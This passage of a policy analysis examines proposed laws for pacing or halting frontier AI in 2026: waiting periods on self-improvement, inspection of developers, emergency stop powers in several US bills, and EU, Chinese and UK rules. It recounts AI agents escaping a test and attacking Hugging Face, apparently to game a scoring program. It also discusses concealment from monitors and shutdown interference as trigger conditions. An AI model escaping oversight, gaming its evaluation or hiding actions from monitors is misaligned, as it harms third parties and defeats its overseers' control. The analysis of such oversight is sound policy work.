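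Such a rule would have to specify the comparison period. If the pace doubled once and stayed there, a comparison with the previous year would eventually show no acceleration, even though progress was still twice as fast as before. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but officials would still need months of results to show that a doubling is sustained, and the faster research would continue in the meantime.

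Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the policy and METR's report and thought the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a government had required a halt at such a threshold, it and Anthropic would probably have ended up in court.

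### Amodei's three essays

Between June and November 2026, Amodei's proposals moved from controls on release towards controls on training and internal use. In June, he wanted qualified third parties to test models above a compute threshold, and the government to have the power to block deployment of any that posed unacceptable risks. He compared this to aviation regulation. He wrote that stricter rules might become necessary, but that he did not want to get ahead of the evidence.

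In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI's growing ability to build the next generation had drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on the rate of unchecked progress and try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe, not halting training.

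The November 30 essay set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. By then he wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well as release.

The speed limit targets full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Amodei considers this dangerous and thinks models may soon be capable of it. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to advance the next frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that safety work would be exempt and that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

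Under the fifth principle, an agency would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power because it rewards developers for building safer technology, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He has not proposed values for the thresholds.

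Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei proposes for the law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident led the company to postpone pretraining of its next model, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, and temporarily limited internal use of one model.

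Other measures affect how Anthropic does its research. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and assesses the safety of major algorithmic advances before using them in training. These steps are costly, but Amodei describes them as experiments, not permanent commitments, so competitors can't count on Anthropic to continue them.

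### How much time a waiting period buys

Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build a new model, and each generation halves the time needed to build the next. The build times are then 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, and so on. In theory, the total never exceeds 240 days, however many generations there are. The first six take about 236 days. If the developer has to wait 75 days after each one, the midpoint of Amodei's range, and does no work on the next model during the wait, six generations take about 686 days.

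This is not a forecast. It assumes that build times keep halving, that neither chips nor slow experiments cause delays, and that every generation is capable enough to trigger a wait. It also counts the wait after the sixth generation.

The assumption that work stops during a wait favours the rule, because the developer could continue with older models that have already completed their own waits. If build time depends only on which model does the work, then when the first new model is finished on day 120, its predecessor can complete 62.5% of the next one during the 75-day wait. The new model then does the rest in 22.5 days. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for later models.

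| Waiting period | Days until the sixth generation may do research, if work stops during waits | Days if older models keep working |
|---|---|---|
| None | 236 | 236 |
| 14 days | 320 | 282 |
| 60 days | 596 | 405 |
| 75 days | 686 | 439 |
| 90 days | 776 | 473 |

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. On these assumptions, a 75-day wait would add about 15 months if work stops, but less than 7 months if older models keep working. Anthropic's 14 days would add about a month and a half.

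The last column also shows an advantage of waiting periods. If a new model is no better at research than the old one, a developer loses nothing by waiting. The rule therefore slows progress the most when AI is speeding up research the most, whereas a compute cap slows the largest projects whether or not AI is doing the research.

Developers could weaken the rule in several ways. Because each generation triggers one wait, they have a reason to put more improvement into each, which would give safety researchers a larger jump to study. They could also make many small improvements, none of which counts as "significantly more capable" than the last. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with a fixed earlier one. If the wait begins when training ends, a developer could use a nearly finished checkpoint for research weeks earlier, so the rule would have to cover checkpoints too.

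### Critics on both sides

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks Amodei's proposed waiting periods would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. This is a fair criticism of the waiting periods, which slow the process but do not end it. The fifth principle could stop a developer if an agency set strict thresholds, but the proposal gives no values for them, so it is unclear whether it would.

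Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, object to judging models one at a time, because nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with a "stamp of approval". The objection applies more to the fifth principle than to the waiting period, which requires no verdict on the model unless an agency wants to extend it. But if people learn little about a model during the 75 days, the waiting period only delays the risk.

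Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them in practice, because the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted would do little of what the essay describes.

Other critics think the plan is too strict or gives power to the wrong people. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. He also thinks that rules for companies that can afford large legal teams would let the leading developers keep newcomers out. But Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier companies, and a fixed waiting period leaves officials little discretion. Le Pogam's concern about officials is stronger where an agency could extend the wait or choose capability thresholds.

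Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that regulation would depend on institutions connected to Anthropic, its investors and its founders. A commercial motive does not make a rule wrong, and a waiting period would also delay Anthropic's own research. But this possible conflict of interest is a good reason for the government to choose and pay the evaluators, and to bar them from taking money from the companies they inspect.

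Another objection is that competitors would catch up. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic was holding models back. A US law would bind both companies but not Chinese developers, which Amodei estimates are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If each 75-day wait delayed American developers by its full length, three waits would more than use up a six-month lead. Amodei would combine the law with tighter controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres.

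### Bounds, monitoring and a shift in resources

The SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal, has a clause on limits on capability growth and on human oversight. A limit on growth has the same measurement problem as a threshold on doubling, and measuring over shorter periods makes it worse. Suppose a developer's score on a benchmark index may rise by at most 5 points a quarter, and each score has an independent error of about 2 points. The error in the difference between two scores is then nearly 3 points, so a developer with a true improvement of 3 points could easily appear to have exceeded the limit.

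Human oversight needs a definition too. A person who approves a training run after reading a one-page summary has some oversight but may not know why the model proposed that run. A clearer rule would list the decisions people must make, such as setting the goals of a training run, and require a record of their reasons.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan announced in late August, would improve the evidence but would not create a stop rule. According to MeriTalk, CAISI would track how well AI systems do AI research on their own, and federal tests before release would have to measure this ability directly. Evaluators could also ask developers how much work they complete without human review and how they calculated that amount. Participation would remain voluntary, so a developer with alarming figures could decline to share them.

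Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggest an alternative to a halt if pacing becomes necessary. The government would specify thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. When a developer crossed one, incentives would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. But a mistaken trigger would do less damage under this plan than under a halt, because staff and chips would stay in use, so a government could justify a lower threshold.

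### Where safety research ends

The exemption for safety work clearly covers using a new model to find security holes in the company's servers, but not using it to design a faster training method for the next model. One of Anthropic's own measures, improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments to make models better aligned, is harder to classify because better data and environments are also among the main ways to make a model more capable.

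Suppose a new model spends ten days repairing training tasks on which agents could cheat. Agents trained on the repaired tasks cheat less and complete more tasks honestly. A law that restricts work based on its purpose would allow the repairs, but the developer could describe much of its ordinary research as serving the same purpose. If the law were based on effect instead, it would forbid the repairs because they make agents more capable, and it would forbid much of the most useful safety work for the same reason.

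A third option is to restrict how the results are used. The developer could use the new model for any safety research during the wait, but could not use the results to train a more capable model until the wait ended. An agency could allow exceptions for urgent repairs. Compliance would be easier to check than a researcher's intentions, since inspectors could compare the code and data used in the next training run with what existed before the wait. The rule would not prevent staff from remembering a good idea and using it later.

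### Checking compliance inside a company

A developer runs an unreleased model on computers it owns or rents, and can record every request. Inspectors could check which teams had access during the wait and how much computing each project used, and could read a sample of the requests. A random sample of 300 sessions would include at least one violation about 95% of the time if 1% of sessions broke the rule, but only about 26% of the time if 0.1% did. An inspector would also have to recognise the violation, which might look like ordinary programming.

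A developer could get around the logs by distilling the new model into an older one and using the older model for research. The rule would therefore have to cover models trained on the new model's output, and inspectors would need to know where training data came from.

Amodei's answer to this problem is embedded evaluators. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture what it calls "employee-like access", and Amodei compares the arrangement to having supervisors work inside banks. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi welcomes the commitment but argues that the evaluators are not getting everything an employee would, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. He also thinks a company could easily produce a risk report that met the letter of a law and revealed little.

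METR's study of Anthropic's research, which was separate from the embedded programme, ran into the same conflict. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him defending the redactions on the grounds that publishing the causes of the speedup could show other developers how to go faster.

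McCandlish's argument is a reasonable one for withholding the evidence from the public, but not from a government inspector bound to secrecy. A legislature could give inspectors the right to see the full records and interview staff, with penalties for false statements. Without such a right, evaluators see only what the company allows, and a company close to a threshold has the most reason to limit their access.

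## Legal powers to stop a model and what sets them off

Inspectors who find a dangerous model inside a company can only report it unless a law authorizes someone to halt it. By early December 2026, the European Commission had that authority over models on the EU market. The US government was holding some models back, but apparently with the developers' cooperation and not under a statute.

### Europe, China and the United Kingdom

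On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 93 allows it to request that a developer restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw the model or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

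Before making a request, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any safeguards it offers binding. To demand safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". For restricting or withdrawing a model, Article 93 requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. The Commission therefore has a lot of discretion, and a developer cannot tell in advance which finding would lead the Commission to restrict its model or withdraw it from the European market.

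The European Commission's power to stop a model is mostly limited to the EU market. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The Commission therefore has little power over a model that a company has only trained and tested, and it cannot stop sales outside the EU.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. Regulators can order a company to suspend a service after serious violations. The measures do not apply to a developer that does not offer its model to the public in mainland China, and they address forbidden content as much as dangerous abilities. The United Kingdom has no law that specifically allows a minister to block a frontier model. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release,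 but only with the developer's agreement.

### How the US government holds models back

In May 2026, the US government announced that a task force from several agencies would test models for national security risks before release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the leading US companies agreed to submit their models. In an executive order of June 2, President Trump told agencies to design a framework under which a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

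Formally, a developer can therefore decline and release its model anyway. In practice, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the administration's request until it got clearance. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that this is common, describing the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The group campaigns for legislation, so it has a reason to make the current system look arbitrary. But Hashim and colleagues also write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

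Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, predicted something like this in June, when he warned in a comment quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that classifying the tests could turn them into a de facto licensing system. Secrecy makes this more likely because a developer cannot compare its treatment with a competitor's. If the government only makes a request, there is no formal order to challenge in court. Informal requests are fast and can address dangers that the drafters of a law did not foresee, but they work only while developers cooperate.

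The White House Accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September, did not change this. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* describes it as voluntary and focused largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Nothing in the accord, as WPXI describes it, would require a developer to halt if an auditor found its model dangerous.

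### Six proposals for a stop power

Members of Congress, Anthropic and the state of California have all proposed a formal power to stop a model. Anthropic has privately shared a draft federal bill, AEGIS, with members of Congress. California's proposal comes from a report Governor Newsom's administration published on November 16.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What triggers a halt | Who decides | What can halt |
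|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill, in committee | An incident that has already happened, such as a loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Secretary of Homeland Security | Operation of a system and access to it |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | House bill, under revision | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Secretary of Commerce | Development, internal use and deployment |
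| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Lack of federal approval | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Release |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Unacceptable danger or, in an emergency, a serious and immediate danger | Secretary of Commerce | Release, with tests before internal use as well |
| AEGIS | Private draft | A near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use |
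| California's proposal | Recommendation that needs legislation | An imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of loss of control | State officials | The model, by the least restrictive effective measure |

The two bills introduced on July 23 have advanced the furthest, though not very far. Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after releasing a discussion draft, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. Representative Lori Trahan has since been reworking the bill, perhaps without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would require more incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement. Representative Ted Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends on January 3.

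Senate leaders have been negotiating another bill, according to a September report by Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would make developers design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some unsafe models, and developers could challenge its decision in federal court. The negotiators, who include the Republican majority leader, John Thune, had not decided how much power the government should have.

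Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because Trump remains president. Lau and colleagues report at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

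### How much harm is enough

The Kill Switch Act sets lower harm thresholds than the FRONTIER Act, but it applies them to harm that has already happened. An official would have to wait for 10 deaths under the Kill Switch Act, and forecast more than 50 deaths or serious injuries under the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors' press release for the Kill Switch Act, quoted in PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, describes the bill as covering a system that can cause "catastrophic harm", but the bill requires the Secretary to determine that a covered incident has occurred.

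However, several kinds of covered incident require no harm. The U.S. House text includes interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An office agent that hid a failed file transfer from its monitoring software would probably qualify. The response has to be proportionate, so the Secretary could suspend one account instead of shutting down the whole system. Although the trigger comes late in a sudden disaster, it allows early action when a danger first appears as small acts of disobedience.

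The FRONTIER Act lists three routes to a catastrophic risk: help with a weapon that is not otherwise publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the developer's or user's control. AEGIS is similar but narrower. Its three sources of risk, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), are a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a model escaping its developer's control.

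The wording around a damage threshold can matter as much as the figure. The FRONTIER Act requires more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Suppose an agent breaks into 500 companies over a year and causes $5 million of damage at each. The total is $2.5 billion, but if every break-in counts as a separate incident, none comes close to the threshold. A court might treat the whole campaign as a single incident, but the bill does not settle the question. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June draft behind the bill left out the single-incident requirement, which California and New York have in their laws. The July text restored it.

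The July text also does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. An attack that destroyed $300 million of equipment and cut the victim's market value by $5 billion would not reach the threshold. The exclusion is sensible, since share prices also fall on rumours, but it means headline figures for the cost of an attack may overstate the damage that counts towards the threshold.

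### What an official has to prove

At a hearing on a FRONTIER Act order, the Secretary of Commerce must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than proof that something is more likely true than not. California's proposal appears stricter. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need "compelling evidence" of an imminent threat. The Kill Switch Act sets no standard of evidence and requires only that the Secretary determine an incident occurred.

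These standards apply to the existence of a risk, so how sure officials are that the risk exists is separate from how likely the disaster is. Suppose officials are 95% sure that a model has a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion cyberattack. Under the FRONTIER Act, the decision would depend on whether a 2% chance is "material", and the bill gives no number. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the risk has to exist now, but the attack might be months away. Read literally, the trigger is easier to meet than the word "imminent" suggests.

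The earlier threshold, F / (F + M), depends only on the harm from a wrongful halt (F) and the harm from a missed danger (M). A state that insisted on being 75% sure a model was dangerous before halting it would therefore be treating a wrongful halt as three times as harmful as a missed danger. Hardly anyone believes this about catastrophes. A better reason for a high standard, which the formula leaves out, is distrust of the officials, who might halt a company's model because its owner had criticised the governor.

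The FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment before any final order, but only if the Secretary has published methods that bear on the finding. The Secretary can therefore avoid the assessment by not publishing any. This discourages publication, even though the field badly needs agreed tests.

### From an order to a court

The FRONTIER Act lets the government halt a model on a preliminary determination, before any hearing. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until April 10 to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order lapses on April 15, so if the Secretary decides on April 10, there are five days left to issue a final order that keeps the model halted. A final order issued on April 13 would last until July 12.

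No court can review the provisional order before the final order is issued, except on constitutional grounds. The developer could therefore lose about six weeks because of an official's preliminary view. The federal district court in Washington can overturn the final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges are usually reluctant to second-guess technical findings under this test.

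The Secretary may limit the order to particular users or purposes, or allow use only with certain safeguards. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This closes the distillation loophole for any model the Secretary has named. A developer that violated the order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully would risk ten years in prison.

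The Kill Switch Act gives developers faster access to a court, but orders under it have no expiry date. The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer, after which silence counts as a refusal. The developer can petition the federal appeals court in Washington at any point in the first 60 days. Asking the Secretary to reconsider does not suspend the order, which could remain in force indefinitely if the government does nothing.

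AEGIS would instead require the government to get a judge's approval before halting a model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that an outside evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk, and the department would then bring its evidence to a federal judge in Washington. This protects developers better than the FRONTIER Act does, because the model stays available until the government has persuaded an independent judge. However, an agent may be doing damage in the meantime. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours in other cases, so the delay could be short if AEGIS allows them to do the same. The judge would still have to understand evidence that experts dispute.

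California's version falls between these. An order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it at once. After each order, the state's emergency services office would have to investigate and update its safety guidance.

Both AEGIS and the July FRONTIER Act would also remove some federal powers. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The restriction covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so a developer could perhaps sue over an informal request that delayed a release. Officials could probably still hold back a model because of a lesser danger, such as help with stealing one company's secrets, since the restriction applies only to actions based on catastrophic risk. AEGIS would likewise bar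 every agency except Commerce from suspending a model. Developers have good reason to support such clauses, since a defined threshold that is hard to reach may suit them better than the current undefined one.

The FRONTIER Act's restriction applies to federal officials, so it would not stop California from issuing its own halt order. A separate clause would block new state requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but California's plan relies on outside verifiers to find the dangerous models. The state might therefore keep the power to halt a model but lose much of the evidence it needs to use that power. Trahan's revised version would preserve state laws that are more protective.

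### Licences and emergency orders

Under a licensing system such as the MONITOR Act's, a developer cannot sell a model until it has satisfied the regulator. Under an emergency power, the developer can sell the model unless an official shows that it is dangerous. The two systems give the same result when the evidence is clear, but when it is unclear, licensing keeps the model off the market and an emergency power allows its sale.

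Suppose developers finish 20 frontier models. Tests show that 12 are safe and 1 is dangerous, and the results for the other 7 are unclear. A licensing system holds back the dangerous model and the 7 unclear ones, while an emergency power holds back only the dangerous one. If one of the 7 unclear models is dangerous, licensing prevents one more disaster but also holds back 6 harmless models. With the earlier invented costs of $2 billion for a wrongful halt and $50 billion for a missed danger, licensing costs $12 billion and saves $50 billion. If a missed danger cost only $10 billion, the emergency power would be the better choice.

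A licensing requirement is much weaker if developers can release a model when the government misses its review deadline. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would require developers to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine their models before release. According to MeriTalk, a review could take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. If the government did not finish in time, the developer could go ahead with the release.

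Suppose the NSA has two teams that each need 40 days per model, and three models arrive on the same day. The teams finish two reviews on day 40 and the third on day 80, which is 20 days after the extended deadline. By then, the third developer could already have released its model. Under a strict licence, it would have had to wait all 80 days. The deadline therefore shifts the risk of an understaffed regulator from the developer to the public.

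Who does the testing affects both systems. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. In its review of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier companies. Gottheimer also thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

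The July FRONTIER Act protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct. A verifier that misses a danger could lose its licence but would rarely have to compensate the victims. Perhaps no company would take the job without this protection, but it also gives a verifier that depends on a developer's fees less reason to report unfavourable findings.

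Neither licensing nor an emergency power is enough by itself. If researchers discover a new danger after a licence is granted, the licence is no help unless the regulator can suspend it. An emergency power requires evidence, and a Secretary who has never had a model tested will find it hard to prove anything about it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, only very large developers must have a verifier, so the Secretary could halt a smaller company's model but might have no test results to justify doing so.

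The SAFE AI Act combines the two, with federal safety standards, testing before internal and external deployment, and an emergency power. It would also allow limits on the growth of capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main bills but criticise its timing, because the emergency power would begin almost immediately while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but would have few of the tests needed to decide whether to do so. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow more than twentyfold before the standards applied.

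### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, between July 11 and 13. OpenAI announced on July 21 that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had caused the incident during an internal test of their hacking abilities. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that the agents attacked the platform's data pipelines and that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". METR's August investigation found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved joined the attack.

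Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill's text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so they had started on it earlier. The bill might not have applied to the attack. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems offered to third parties. OpenAI was testing its agents and was not yet offering one of the models.

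A government lawyer could answer the first objection by pointing out that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an agent attacking another company's computers has left that environment. METR concluded that the agents' main goal was to learn how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI probably had not intended that goal, so the attack looks like a loss-of-control scenario. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still taking part in "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define.

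The second objection is harder to answer. The bill covers a company that makes "such technology" available to others and earned enough revenue from it in the previous year. A court could decide that OpenAI was covered because of its other products, or that the unreleased model was exempt because nobody could buy it. The sponsors could easily fix this by covering any system a large developer operates, whether or not it is on sale.

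The FRONTIER Act has no such gap, because its emergency power covers development and internal use. The attack was also a type of conduct the Act covers, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight by agents that had escaped control. But nothing on the public record suggests it came near the required scale. Baker Botts noted in November that no incident disclosed by a leading AI company had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

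The Secretary would need only an imminent risk of harm on that scale, not past harm. Many companies use software from Hugging Face, so an official could argue that the same agents might next have spread malicious code through the platform. OpenAI would reply that the agents had shown no sign of doing this and that it had since contained them. Under a standard of adequate evidence, the Secretary might win a provisional order. A final order would be harder to defend after OpenAI had fixed its test environment, because the Secretary must rescind an order once the imminent risk has passed.

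A report and an investigation would have been more likely than a halt. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model, whatever the damage. If the developer is very large, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could then order a special assessment by a licensed verifier. The findings might still lead to an emergency order. A halt would have been even less likely under AEGIS, which uses the same harm figures but requires a judge's approval.

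The MONITOR Act's licence would not have prevented the test, because OpenAI was not releasing the model. The SAFE AI Act does require testing before internal deployment, but the agents escaped during such a test, so the bill would need separate rules on how securely developers run their own evaluations. The bill's emergency power might have applied, because one of its sponsors described the trigger as a "serious and immediate danger", which need not threaten 50 people. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI.

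California's proposal fits the case best. It would allow an order based on a serious risk of loss of control, with no minimum number of deaths, and hundreds of agents attacking an outside company would be fairly compelling evidence of that risk. The European Commission's power took effect 20 days after the attack ended. The Commission could now restrict GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU over a similar incident, but a market restriction would not affect an unreleased model.

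None of these powers could have stopped the attack while it was happening. It ended on July 13, and OpenAI did not establish until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. A later order could only have prevented further tests or training, some of which OpenAI suspended on its own. The Kill Switch Act would have given the company 15 days, until August 4, to report the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, so officials would have heard about it from the victim first.

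## What would make a government use its power to stop

An official with the power to halt a technology may still decide not to. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have grounded the model at once. That December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, as a House committee later disclosed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

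A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day and European regulators followed on March 12, while the FAA still said it saw no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the model on March 13, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents. The grounding lasted 20 months and ended after Boeing changed the flight-control software.

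### Halts without a crash

The US government has also halted research that had not killed anyone. In October 2014, it stopped funding new gain-of-function studies, meaning those likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. Scientists had argued about such work since 2011, when two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. Then, in the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The pause stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later exempted 10 of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such proposals.

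The government could stop this virus research easily because it was paying for it. It does not pay for frontier models, so it would have to order a company to stop work the company funds itself. Restarting would also be harder than it was for the Boeing 737 MAX, whose engineers knew which software had failed. If an agent evaded its developer's controls, nobody could point to a single faulty part, and a government would probably have to settle for a review procedure, as it did with the virus research.

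Foreign governments pressured the FAA to ground the Boeing 737 MAX by grounding it first. No country gains an advantage by flying a dangerous aircraft for longer than its neighbours, but many officials believe that the country that continues developing AI the longest will win.

### A visible accident

The Hugging Face attack alarmed people without killing anyone, so it resembles the laboratory accidents of 2014 more than a plane crash. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He guesses that changing President Trump's mind, or overriding his veto, would take another event at least as shocking, perhaps an attack that interrupts services ordinary people use or, at the extreme, a pandemic caused by AI. Wiblin wants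 AI development to slow down, but the history of the Boeing 737 MAX gives his guess some support.

The attack seems to have had little effect on how many people think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% in February, and an AP-NORC poll covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) found 64% in late September. The two are not quite comparable, since 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the later poll chose an answer. Most voters were already worried before the attack, so it probably did more to make politicians feel they had to respond than to change public opinion.

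A more serious accident could also lead to a worse law. Wiblin expects legislators who know little about AI to join the debate at that point, and some to see interfering with the companies as a benefit in itself. He thinks people should draft good legislation now, while there is time to think. Thresholds written in advance would give angry legislators something more precise to enact.

### What voters say they want

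Support for a stop depends heavily on the alternatives pollsters offer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most useful of the September polls because it separates stopping from slowing down. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results of a Politico survey that offered no option to slow down. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports on a question about the bill to ban superintelligence.

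| Poll | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | What US companies should do about the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down; 14% keep the current pace; 5% go faster |
| Politico, September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | Pause because AI is good enough now, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause; 31% continue; 22% don't know |
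| Data for Progress, early September | More than 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support; 25% oppose |

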